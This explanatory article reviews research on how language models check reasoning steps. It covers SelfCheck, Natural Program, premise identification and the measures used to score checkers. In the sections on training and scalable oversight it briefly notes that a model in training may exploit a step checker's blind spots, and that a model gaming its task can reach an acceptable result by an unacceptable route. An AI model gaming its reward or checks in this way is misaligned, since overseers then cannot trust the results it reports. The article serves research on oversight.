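# Why language models check reasoning steps badly when asked directly

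## What it means to check one step of a solution

A large language model is a program that writes text a small piece at a time, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. It can write out a solution to an arithmetic or physics problem line by line. It can also read a solution, its own or another model's, and judge whether the working is correct, but models have proved weak at this. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, a mixture of sound and faulty solutions, and it called nearly all of them correct. But "checking" covers several different jobs, and a model can do one of them well and another badly.

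### Solutions written as steps

Researchers call the written working a chain of thought. The name comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* by Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), who showed models a few problems with full working before the problem they wanted solved. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. The method more than doubled the scores of the largest models they tried on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Developers have since trained reasoning models to write long working before they answer, without needing examples. They usually do this by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for good results).

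Each additional step is another chance to go wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the solution, the chance of completing *t* steps without an error is *p*^*t*. At 99% per step, that gives 90% for ten steps, 61% for fifty and 37% for a hundred. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve for the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to *s*, and get ln *s* / ln *p*. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step therefore has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing about 693.

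The formula assumes that errors occur independently, at a constant rate, and that the model never corrects one. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that the estimate is imprecise when errors aren't independent. Real models can do worse or better than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns and found that earlier errors made new ones more likely, though not in reasoning models. Catching errors along the way has a much larger effect. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved a puzzle that needs just over a million moves without a mistake, by sampling each move repeatedly until one candidate led the others by a fixed number of votes.

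### Premises and conditional correctness

A step is one numbered sentence or line of a solution. It draws on the question and earlier steps, but rarely on all of them. The parts it needs are its premises. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines a step's premises as statements that are together enough for a reader to verify the step, but no longer enough if any one is removed.

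A step is conditionally correct if it follows from its premises, whether or not those premises are true. *SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023) checks steps for this property because a solution is correct if every step has it and the last step answers the question. If the first step follows from the question, it is true of the situation the question describes. If the second follows from the question and the first step, it is also true, and so on to the last step. A checker can therefore check each step separately, taking everything the step relies on as given.

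The logic does not run backwards. A solution with wrong steps can still end in the right answer, as in this one:

*A baker makes 6 trays of 8 rolls, sells 30 rolls, and packs the rest in bags of 6. How many bags does the baker fill?*

1. The baker makes 6 × 8 = 46 rolls.
2. After the sale, 46 − 30 = 16 rolls remain.
3. The baker fills 16 ÷ 6 = 3 bags.

The answer, 3, is correct because there are 48 rolls, 18 remain, and they fill 3 bags. But the multiplication in step 1 and the division in step 3 are both wrong, and the two errors happen to cancel. Step 2 subtracts correctly, so it is conditionally correct, but 16 is not the number of rolls left. Mukherjee and colleagues call a step an accumulation error when it follows from its premises but at least one of them is wrong.

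Test sets differ in how they treat steps that derive from an earlier mistake, which matters when comparing their scores. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of olympiad-level solutions, counts these steps as wrong. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) regard the status of all steps after the first error as debatable and ask only where that error is.

Real models produce solutions like the baker's. Ling and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3.5 had to find how much more likely a roll above 3 on a six-sided die is than two even rolls in a row. It calculated the two probabilities as 1/3 and 1/12. The correct values are 1/2 and 1/4, but both pairs differ by 1/4, so its final answer of 25% was right.

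How often a right answer contains a wrong step depends on the problems. Wei and colleagues read 50 right answers to grade-school problems and found faulty reasoning in two. In ProcessBench, where experts marked solutions from a dozen open models, the share of right answers with a wrong step was 3.5% on grade-school problems, 18.8% on a set of competition problems and 51.8% on the hardest olympiad set. The share also depends on what counts as an error. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports 50–69% for three small models, but that figure is based on a reasoning score with a cut-off chosen for that study.

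Newer and stronger models still make false steps in solutions that reach the right answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected physics solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found a false step in 24 of the 154 with correct answers. Most of these were harmless because the model had repaired the slip, or made it in a side remark, or the answer did not depend on the exact figure. The argument for the answer failed in only two of the 24.

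A solution with wrong steps can still reach the right answer if its errors cancel, or if the model draws the answer from memory. According to *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), models can often give the right answer without any working, so a model whose derivation is failing can jump straight to it. *GRACE* (2026), a test of reasoning over supplied documents, has cases where the model replaces what the document states with something from memory, and others where it corrects itself midway but leaves the wrong step in place.

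### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

A whole-solution check of the baker's solution gives one verdict on all three lines. The correct verdict is "wrong", even though the answer is right. A step check judges a single line, such as line 2, given the question and line 1. First-error location identifies the earliest wrong line, here line 1, or reports that there is none. Correction produces a repaired solution.

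A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. A checker that rejects the baker's solution because of line 3 is right that the solution is wrong, but it has missed the first error. A model that rewrites the lines as 48, 18 and 3 may have solved the problem again without noticing any error in the original. For this reason, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and correcting separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They found that models that were poor at finding a mistake could often fix it once someone told them where it was.

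People also find it harder to locate an error than to detect one. In a pilot for the physics study, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators mark the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error.

Step checks can be combined to judge a whole solution and locate its first error. The solution passes if every step passes, and otherwise the first error is at the earliest step that fails. Pandit and colleagues judge whole solutions this way, though the checker's mistakes add up over a long solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argue in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that, when there is no answer key, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake.

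### Ways of asking

The simplest way to check a step is to show the model the step with its context and ask, in a single request, whether the step is correct. This is called a direct check. The alternative is to split the check into several requests, for instance one to pick out the premises and another to judge the step against them.

The prompt for a direct check can be written with or without examples. A one-example prompt includes one worked example of the task, and a zero-example prompt includes none. Papers usually call these "one-shot" and "zero-shot", but "one-shot" is easy to misread as "in a single attempt".

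A third choice is whether the model gives only a verdict or reasons first. Tyen and colleagues compared a bare yes or no for each step with a version in which the model first wrote several sentences of reasoning about the step. One-word verdicts can explain only some of the poor early results, because other direct checks also asked for reasoning. Ling and colleagues ended their request by asking the model to think step by step, and Miao and colleagues tried a direct check that told the model to consider what the step relies on before concluding "Correct", "Wrong" or "Not Sure".

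In 2026, models still commonly write an analysis before giving a verdict. The standard prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) requires it. A current model may also check the steps without being asked. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that only has to judge the outcome first inspects individual steps as it reasons. So a direct check with a reasoning model is a single request, but the model often analyzes the solution at length before it answers.

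### Measuring a checker

If a checker answers "correct" for all of 50 right solutions and 50 wrong ones, it has a catch rate of zero, because it calls none of the wrong solutions wrong. Its false alarm rate, the share of right solutions that it calls wrong, is also zero. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on right solutions (100%) and on wrong ones (0%), which is 50%, the same as coin-flipping.

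Ling and colleagues ran almost exactly this test, with 50 sound and 50 faulty solutions from each of six problem sets. On GSM8K, with no examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 accepted 98% of the sound solutions and caught 4% of the faulty ones, for a balanced accuracy of 51%. On the other five sets it scored between 50% and 52%.

Plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy when there are equal numbers of right and wrong items. But most steps that a good model writes are right, so the two measures can differ. The table uses 1,000 hypothetical steps, of which 50 are wrong.

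| Checker | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "correct" | 0% | 0% | 95% | 50% |
| Always answers "wrong" | 100% | 100% | 5% | 50% |
| Catches 40 of the 50 wrong steps, flags 95 of the 950 right ones | 80% | 10% | 89.5% | 85% |

Plain accuracy ranks the useless checker in the first row higher than the useful one in the last row. The catch rate alone misleads in the opposite direction, because it favors checkers that flag too much. Among the eight checkers that Yeadon and colleagues tested on physics solutions, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest catch rate, 97%, because it flagged nearly everything, including 92% of the sound solutions. Its balanced accuracy was 52.5%.

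Some test sets instead report the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, usually called F1. It drops more sharply when the two accuracies are far apart, and it is zero for a checker that always answers "correct". Users can't tell from either measure how far to trust a particular alarm. The useful checker in the table raises 135 alarms, and 95 of them are false because right steps far outnumber wrong ones.

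### What step checking is for

Checking steps can help choose the best of many solutions a model writes to the same problem. Lightman and colleagues trained a model on 800,000 human judgments of single steps, then scored each solution by multiplying together the probabilities that its steps were right. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, the top-scoring solution out of 100 was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a checker trained only on final results and 61.3% for a majority vote among the answers. Miao and colleagues combine step checking with voting by weighting each solution's vote according to how well its steps scored.

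Step checking is also used in training. A developer can reward a model for its final answer alone, but then the baker's solution earns full marks. Rewards for single steps give more information about what went right or wrong. *VeriGate* (2026) says that comparison with a known answer is reliable and hard to cheat, whereas a learned step checker can be biased, and the model in training may learn to exploit its blind spots.

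Step checking could also help people supervise work that they cannot easily check themselves, a problem known as scalable oversight. Human checking is slow even where it is possible. Pandit and colleagues needed more than 500 hours of expert labour to mark 1,860 steps, or over 15 minutes per step. The annotators for ProcessBench, who had doctoral-level training in mathematics, hesitated so much over olympiad problems that Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions, and the team still discarded about 30% of the items for lack of agreement. Yeadon and colleagues warn that a model that games its task can reach an acceptable result by an unacceptable route, and a supervisor who looks only at the result will approve it.

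## Experiments that compare ways of asking

SelfCheck provides the first evidence that directly asking a model to check a single step works badly. Miao and colleagues wanted a model to find errors in its own solutions without extra training or examples tailored to each kind of problem. When they asked GPT-3.5 to check each step directly, it did only a little better than guessing. They proposed three causes and designed a longer procedure to get around them.

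### Why a direct check might fail

One explanation is that a direct check requires a model to do too much in a single response. The model has to work out what the step is doing, find the parts of the question and the earlier steps that it uses, and then judge it. Another is that the text models learn from contains less checking than solving, so they have had less practice at checking. Finally, a checker may tend to make the same mistakes as the generator, especially if they are the same model. A model that has learned a false rule about circles may use it both to write a wrong step and to approve that step.

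Miao and colleagues tested whether a direct check requires too much of a model by comparing prompts that split the work to different degrees. They asserted that checking is rare in training text but did not count how often it occurs. They also did not measure how often the checker and the generator make the same mistakes, though they ran one relevant experiment in which one model checked another's solutions.

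### Redoing a step without seeing it

In their method, called regenerate and compare, the model redoes a step without seeing the original, then compares the two results. They illustrate it with a problem that asks for the area inside the curve formed by the complex numbers *z* for which the real part of 1/*z* equals 1/6. The generator writes *z* as *x* + *yi* and correctly reaches 6*x* = *x*² + *y*² in step 4. Step 5 should complete the square to get the standard equation of a circle, but it gives (*x* − 3/2)² + *y*² = 9/4, which wrongly expands to 3*x* = *x*² + *y*². The last two steps read off a radius of 3/2 and an area of 9π/4. The correct radius is 3 and the correct area is 9π.

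SelfCheck checks step 5 in four separate requests. In target extraction, the model sees the question and the solution up to step 5, and describes in one sentence what the step does. It answers that the step completes the square to rewrite the equation in the standard form of a circle. The description must be brief and must not copy the step, because extra detail could carry over the error.

In information collection, the model receives the question, split into numbered sentences, and the earlier steps. Asked which of these step 5 directly follows from, it picks only step 4. In regeneration, the model receives step 4 and the one-sentence target, but not step 5, and derives its own result, (*x* − 3)² + *y*² = 9.

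In the comparison stage, the model sees both versions and decides whether the new one "supports", "contradicts" or "is not directly related to" the conclusion of the original. The two circles have different centers and radii, so the model answers "contradicts". The third option covers steps with more than one right result, such as simplifying an equation.

SelfCheck doesn't check the regenerated step. In this example, the model adds and subtracts 9 on both sides, which changes nothing, and then writes the right circle without properly deriving it. If it had written a wrong circle, SelfCheck could have rejected a correct step. If the original step had been wrong and the model had repeated the mistake, the two versions would have agreed and the error would have passed. The method therefore works only if the model usually regenerates steps correctly and its remaining mistakes differ from the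 generator's.

### Turning step checks into a score

SelfCheck combines the step verdicts into a confidence score between 0 and 1 for the whole solution. If *c* steps come back as "contradicts" and *u* as "is not directly related to", the score is

*w* = 2 / (1 + *e*^(*c* + 0.3*u*))

A solution with no failed checks scores 1. One contradicted step lowers the score to 2 / (1 + *e*), or about 0.54, and two lower it to about 0.24. A single "not directly related" result lowers it only to 0.85. In the circle problem, the steps after step 5 follow correctly from it, so they are conditionally correct. A perfect run would mark only step 5 as contradicted, and the solution would score 0.54.

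The checks make mistakes, so Miao and colleagues made the score fall gradually rather than let one failed check rule out a solution. Passed checks do not raise the score, since having more steps does not make a solution more likely to be right. But each extra step is another chance for a false alarm, so a long correct solution will tend to score lower than a short one.

Suppose two solutions give the wrong answer, 9π/4, and each has one contradicted step, while a third gives the right answer, 9π, and has none. In a vote weighted by these scores, the wrong answer wins by 1.08 to 1. If the checker had contradicted two steps in each wrong solution, their combined score would have been 0.48 and the right answer would have won.

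### What each change to the prompt added

Miao and colleagues compared the procedure with simpler versions to find out which parts of it matter. They used GPT-3.5 and 100 questions from MathQA, a set of multiple-choice problems that they describe as middle-school level. The accuracies are for judging whole solutions, even when the checker works through them one step at a time.

| Way of checking | What the checker sees | Balanced accuracy |
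|---|---|---|
| Whole-solution check | The question and the complete solution | 55.0% |
| Direct check of each step | The question, all earlier steps and the step | 57.2% |
| Error check | Only the selected context and the step | 63.1% |
| Error check with one example | The same, plus one worked check | 64.2% |
| Regenerate and compare | The selected context and the target, then both versions of the step | 66.7% |

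Checking one step at a time scored only 2.2 points higher than checking the whole solution at once. GPT-3.5 called most solutions correct when it judged them whole, much as Ling and colleagues had found. Checking steps separately hardly changed this as long as each check still had to handle every part of the task.

The largest difference, 5.9 points, is between the direct check and the error check. The error check keeps the information-collection stage, so the model judges a step against a few selected sentences instead of the whole question and everything before the step. The gain fits the idea that a direct check requires the model to do too much at once. But the error check's prompt also tells the model to look for grounding errors (such as numbers that come from nowhere), reasoning errors and calculation errors, while the direct check only asks whether the step is correct. The experiment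 cannot separate the effects of these two changes, so either could account for the gain.

A worked example adds another 1.1 points. The example, from Ling and colleagues, checks reasoning about the cost of some fruit that contains numbers with no source and miscalculates 5 + *x* + 2*x* as 5 + 4*x*. The sample answer traces every number, examines the logic, redoes each calculation and rejects the reasoning. GPT-3.5 still did slightly worse with this guidance than when it redid the step.

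Regenerate and compare beats the error check by 3.6 points without the example and by 2.5 with it. Miao and colleagues take this as support for their view that models are better at generating than at checking. It gives that view some support but doesn't show why regenerating works better. Models may be worse at checking because they have seen less of it, or the gain may come from hiding the original step, so that its error cannot influence the model. Regenerate and compare also uses two requests where the error check uses one, which lets the model do more work on each step. Having the model redo the step with the original in view would have helped separate these possibilities.

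The sample is also small, and Miao and colleagues give no margins of error for these accuracies. With one solution per question, each figure would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With ten per question, it would be at least 1.5 points, and more if solutions to the same question tend to fail together. The differences of one to four points between neighboring rows could therefore be due to chance. The 9.5-point gap between the direct check and the full method is more convincing, though they used some MathQA training questions while writing their prompts, which may have favored the full method. Even the full method's accuracy is only 66.7%.

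### What checking added to final answers

The checks can improve a vote even when they are far from perfect. In one experiment, Miao and colleagues had a model write two solutions to each question. If both are right or both are wrong, no weighting can change the result. If only one is right, an unweighted vote has a 50% chance of choosing it, and the checker helps by giving it more weight. The last column of the table, calculated from their published figures, shows how often the weighted vote chose the right solution on these divided questions, where guessing would give 50%. MATH is a set of competition problems.

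| Generator | Checker | Problems | Unweighted vote | With SelfCheck | Right choice when solutions are divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 71.7% | 74.3% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | MathQA | 59.2% | 64.6% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | MATH | 35.8% | 38.0% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GSM8K | 87.1% | 86.9% | 48% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | MathQA | 78.3% | 80.9% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | MATH | 47.9% | 51.3% | 67% |
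| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 87.1% | 88.1% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | MathQA | 78.3% | 81.2% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | MATH | 47.9% | 48.9% | 55% |

Checking its own solutions to GSM8K did not improve GPT-4's accuracy, which changed by −0.2 points with a standard error of 0.2. When GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, checked the same solutions, accuracy rose by 1.0 ± 0.3 points. Miao and colleagues suggest that this is because different models make different mistakes. GPT-4 was the better checker on the harder MATH problems, where GPT-3.5 often cannot do the steps itself. GPT-4 added 3.4 ± 0.6 points there, and GPT-3.5 added 1.0 ± 0.8.

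The GSM8K result rests on very few questions. The GPT-4 experiments used 500 questions from each set, and on GSM8K the two solutions differed on only 41 of them (8.2%). The two checkers' scores differ by six questions. But *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a later study of many more pairings, supports the general pattern. It reports that models gain little from checking themselves, and that the gain from checking shrinks as the generator's and checker's solutions become more alike.

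SelfCheck can also discard solutions that score badly. With GPT-3.5 on MathQA, raising the cut-off increased the share of accepted solutions that were correct from 59.4% to 82.2%, but it also meant rejecting more correct ones. On GSM8K, the share rose only from 67.5% to 76.5%.

### Later tests of redoing the work

No one seems to have rerun the five-way comparison on newer models, but several studies have tested parts of it. *Soft Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the regenerate-and-compare method, though it regenerates whole answers instead of single steps. To choose a checker for a method that searches among a model's possible answers, the paper compares one that judges an answer with one that writes a new answer and checks whether the two match.

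Regenerating had a higher plain accuracy than judging on GSM8K (78.0% against 75.9%) and on StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions (71.7% against 63.9%). The two tied at 82.7% on SVAMP, another arithmetic set. On GSM-Hard, which puts larger numbers into GSM8K problems, regenerating did far worse (40.7% against 60.9%).

The models in the study mostly fail GSM-Hard. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, answered only 14% of the questions correctly with ordinary step-by-step prompting and no examples. This suggests that most of the answers being checked were wrong. If so, a checker that scored only 40.7% must have accepted many wrong answers, which means the regenerated answers often matched the wrong originals. So redoing the work doesn't guarantee independent mistakes, at least on problems that are too hard for the model.

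Zhu and colleagues got their best results, 87.6% accuracy on GSM8K and 78.2% on GSM-Hard, from a checker that read several candidate answers before writing its own. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) also recommend showing a checker several solutions, because errors are likely where the solutions disagree. They found that Gemini 1.5 Pro checked poorly without such help. They also recommend having the checker rewrite a solution as a formal proof, with a theorem and lemmas, before judging it.

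One of their examples shows how much a good checker can add to voting. Gemini wrote 200 solutions to a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and only one reached the right answer, 601. The most common answer was 1, which appeared in 124 solutions. Over repeated checks, the right solution averaged a score of 98%, and the solutions that answered 1 averaged 36%.

Researchers still ask models from 2026 to redo steps, although not always to measure checking. In *Stepwise-Querying*, Yu, Wang and Wang (2026) ask DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 to derive each step of a draft solution and then compare the result with the draft. Their example is the equation √((*x* − 1)²) = 2 with a draft answer of *x* = 3. A model explaining this answer can substitute 3, confirm that it works and miss the other solution, *x* = −1. But their prompts include the draft, and their experiments measure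 how well smaller models learn from the resulting text, not how many errors the procedure catches.

### Asking for reasoning and strictness

Asking the model to write out its reasoning before the verdict helps somewhat. In *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), Qwen2-Math-72B checked steps with and without written reasoning. Its F1 score for detecting errors was 0.400 with reasoning and 0.352 without. Its accuracy was higher without reasoning, at 83.8% against 77.4%, but mainly because it answered "no error" to most steps and most steps were right.

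In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter prompt for locating the first error in ProcessBench solutions. The standard prompt tells the model to review the solution paragraph by paragraph. The stricter one also tells it to recalculate and to be "as critical as possible". With the stricter prompt, Qwen3-8B's F1 score rose from 65.9 to 69.9. On the competition problems from MATH, the model located the first error in 66.8% of faulty solutions, up from 58.4%, and raised slightly fewer false alarms.

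The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B also improved on F1, from 20.9 to 25.1, but the gain is misleading because the stricter wording mostly made the model reject more solutions. On the MATH problems, it located 18.0% of first errors instead of 14.5%, while its false alarm rate rose from 15.8% to 41.6%. The average of its two accuracies fell from 49% to 38%, but F1 still rose because it depends heavily on the lower of the two.

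The wording did not improve Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode on the harder, olympiad-level solutions of Hard2Verify either. A different prompt, which tells the model to act as a strict grader, raised the share of first errors the model located from 12.8% to 18.0%, but it also raised false alarms from 6.0% to 21.4%.

Zhou and colleagues also read some of the failed checks by Qwen3-8B under the standard prompt. In several, the model had repeated the faulty step instead of recalculating it. One solution simplified (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 to *x* + 44, and the checker accepted this, although the correct result is *x* + 59. A checker that had to do the subtraction without seeing the original result could not have copied this mistake.

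### Splitting the check on newer models

More recent experiments also support splitting a check into smaller parts. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared checking a whole proof once with several ways of checking it more than once. The best method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof if any check finds an error. On 300 olympiad-level proofs, GPT-5-mini with a single check accepted 92.3% of the correct proofs and caught about 68% of the wrong ones, a figure inferred from its F1 score. With the best method, which used up to seven checks per proof, it accepted 85.7% of the correct proofs and caught 84.2% of the wrong ones.

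Part of this gain comes from checking more often, but how the checks combine also matters. A majority vote over repeated whole-proof checks barely helped, because it misses any error that most of the checks miss. Under the stricter rule, a single objection is enough. Huang and colleagues also found that checking a proof in parts could detect more errors than repeating the whole-proof check with a similar amount of compute.

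The rise in false alarms is partly due to mistakes in the human labels. The researchers read 20 of GPT-5-mini's false alarms and judged that 10 identified critical errors the human graders had missed, 6 identified minor errors, and 4 were baseless. But for the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were baseless.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) comes closer to the original comparison, with much stronger models and harder material. The test used 21 AI-written proofs, 11 valid and 10 flawed, for FirstProof, a set of research-level problems. For a flawed proof, the checker also had to identify a faulty step. The counts in the table are averages over three runs.

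| Way of checking | Flawed proofs caught (of 10) | Valid proofs rejected (of 11) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 7.67 | 2.67 | 76% |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 8 | 3.67 | 73% |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 2 | 86% |
| Codex 5.4, with premises written out | 10 | 3 | 86% |

Even the whole-proof checks scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, on far harder material than GPT-3.5 was given in 2023. Splitting the proof into sentences still seems to help. The whole-proof prompt for Codex already included instructions to be strict and to read sentence by sentence, but Codex did better when it received the sentences one at a time. But there were only 21 proofs, and the improvement amounts to fewer than three of them.

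In the last version, Codex has to write out a detailed derivation of each step, listing what the step takes from the proof and what it takes from outside, with a proof or a source for every outside result. This caught the one flawed proof that the sentence-by-sentence check missed, but it also rejected one more valid proof, so the total stayed at 18 out of 21. Codex rejected some valid proofs because it took definitions too literally. For one problem, it rejected both valid proofs because the definition of a certain kind of matrix allows zeros on the diagonal, but specialists assume there are none.

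Sun also asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to find any flaws or gaps in each proof, instead of asking whether the proof was correct. Gemini reached the right verdict on all 21 with that single request. The wording may have helped, but FirstProof solutions and discussions are public, and Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from them.

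## Experiments that change how much context the checker sees

In their error check, Miao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 less context and more guidance at the same time, so they could not tell which change helped. Ling and colleagues had already varied context and guidance separately.

In the first experiments, GPT-3.5 checked whole solutions and approved nearly all of them. Adding two worked examples to the prompt barely helped. Overall, it accepted 97% of the sound solutions and caught 7% of the flawed ones. Questions about dates were the only type on which it caught more than 6%.

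Ling and colleagues suspected that irrelevant context makes models check steps badly. A step usually depends on only a few of the facts the model sees, and other researchers had just shown that irrelevant facts easily distract models when they solve problems. If such facts also distract models when they check steps, a model should do better when it sees only the premises of each step.

### Steps that cite their premises

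Ling and colleagues have the generator name the premises as it writes. In their format, Natural Program, the model first copies the question out as numbered statements. It then writes steps that continue the numbering, and each step cites the statements it uses. The baker's solution would look like this:

- #1. The baker makes 6 trays of 8 rolls.
- #2. The baker sells 30 rolls.
- #3. The baker packs the rest in bags of 6.
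- #4. How many bags does the baker fill?
- #5. (by #1) The baker makes 6 × 8 = 46 rolls.
- #6. (by #2, #5) After the sale, 46 − 30 = 16 rolls remain.
- #7. (by #3, #4, #6) Final step: the baker fills 16 ÷ 6 = 3 bags.

GPT-3.5 learned the format from a single example. To check statement #6, it sees only #2, #5 and #6, and is told to double-check the reasoning and end with "yes" or "no". With one worked check in the prompt, balanced accuracy rose to 69% across six problem sets. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 accepted 84% of the sound solutions and caught 84% of the flawed ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%.

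The format also creates a new kind of failure, in which the check rejects a correct calculation because of its citation. In one problem, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less in April. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 but cited only the statement about April, so the check rejected the step. Ling and colleagues count the rejection as a success because the citation was wrong. But it discards a right answer, and they name such cases as a major reason final answers became slightly less accurate when they filtered out solutions that failed the check.

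The check missed other errors, including one GPT-3.5 made on a word problem. Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, receives more pennies, and the question asks how many pennies she has now. GPT-3.5 converted the quarters into 250 pennies. The arithmetic is right, but the question asks for the number of penny coins. A checker that sees only the cited statement has little chance of noticing the misreading.

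### Less context or a worked example?

Ling and colleagues then changed the context and the example one at a time. The table gives averages over the six problem sets.

| What GPT-3.5 checks | Worked examples | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution | 0 | 98% | 4% | 51% |
| Whole solution | 2 | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| Each step, full context | 1 | 66% | 48% | 57% |
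| Each step, minimal premises | 0 | 75% | 31% | 53% |
| Each step, minimal premises | 1 | 85% | 54% | 69% |

With an example in the prompt, cutting the context down to the premises raised the score by 12 points. Without an example, checking with the trimmed context scored 53%, about the same as judging whole solutions, so trimming did not help by itself. The experiments did not test full context without an example, which leaves open how much the example would have helped there.

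Adding the example mainly raised the catch rate, while trimming the context mainly raised the share of sound solutions accepted. This is easier to see without Last Letters, an unusual task on which every version failed. On the other five sets, adding the example to the trimmed check raised the catch rate from 21% to 64% and lowered the share of sound solutions accepted from 88% to 82%. Trimming the context with the example in place raised the catch rate from 56% to 64% and the share of sound solutions accepted from 59% to 82%.

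Models asked directly to check reasoning approve almost everything, but GPT-3.5 rejected two in five sound solutions when given the full context and an example. Trimming the context mainly removed false alarms, while the example did more to make the model object to errors. The example may have taught the model how to check, or only made it more likely to answer "no".

Each set had 50 sound and 50 flawed items, so balanced accuracy on one set has a standard error of up to 5 points. The standard error of the six-set averages is about 2 points, so the 12-point gain from trimming and the 16-point gain from the example are unlikely to be due to chance.

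### A task with nothing to leave out

In Last Letters, a model has to join the last letters of several words, so that "Nora Bell Finch" gives "alh". Each step depends on all the earlier ones, so trimming the context removes almost nothing. With minimal premises and an example, GPT-3.5 accepted 96% of the sound solutions and caught 6% of the flawed ones, for a balanced accuracy of 51%. The results with full context were nearly identical.

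Ling and colleagues attribute the failure to this heavy dependence between steps. If they are right, the result counts against their first suspicion that irrelevant context was to blame, since this task has hardly any. GPT-3.5 could do the task itself, answering 93% of the questions correctly when it wrote ten solutions in the new format and took a vote. The result fits better with Miao and colleagues' broader idea that a check can require a model to handle too much at once.

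Without the example, GPT-3.5 made the opposite mistake on this task, rejecting 88% of the sound solutions and 80% of the flawed ones. It seems to have had no real ability to tell them apart, and the answer it gave more often depended on the prompt.

### Finding the premises afterwards

Most solutions don't cite their premises. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore have a model identify them after the solution is written, much as SelfCheck does in its information-collection stage. They want the model to list all the statements needed to verify each step, and no others.

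The PERL dataset, built to test this idea, contains 607 solutions to problems from four collections, including GSM8K and MATH. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote the solutions. Some are correct, some are wrong, and others were correct until GPT-4o inserted an error and adjusted the later steps to match. OpenAI's o1-preview labeled the premises and errors. Two of the paper's authors reviewed 71 samples and disagreed with 4 of o1-preview's premise labels and 5 of its error labels.

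Large models were good at finding premises. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B found between 89% and 98% of them, depending on the collection. They also listed some unnecessary steps, but extra premises usually don't make a step impossible to verify, as missing ones can. Smaller models missed more, and Qwen 2.5 7B found only 60–73%. Asking about each earlier step separately did not help GPT-4o much, because it then included steps that mattered only indirectly.

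Mukherjee and colleagues then compared a direct check, in which the model saw the question and all earlier steps, with a check based on premises. The model classified each step as correct, wrong in itself or an accumulation error. The last column shows the results when the checker used o1-preview's premises instead of its own.

| Checker | Problems | Full context | Premises found by the checker | Premises from o1-preview |
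|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GSM8K | 68.5% | 79.8% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o | MATH | 66.5% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GSM8K | 71.4% | 81.9% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MATH | 69.8% | 75.5% | 74.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 58.6% | 64.5% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 60.2% | 54.9% | 56.5% |

The last two columns are nearly the same for the larger models. These models can find what a step depends on when that is their only task, so this part of checking does not hold them back. Llama 3.1 8B did worse on MATH with premises than with full context, even when o1-preview had chosen the premises, so poorly chosen premises explain little of its decline.

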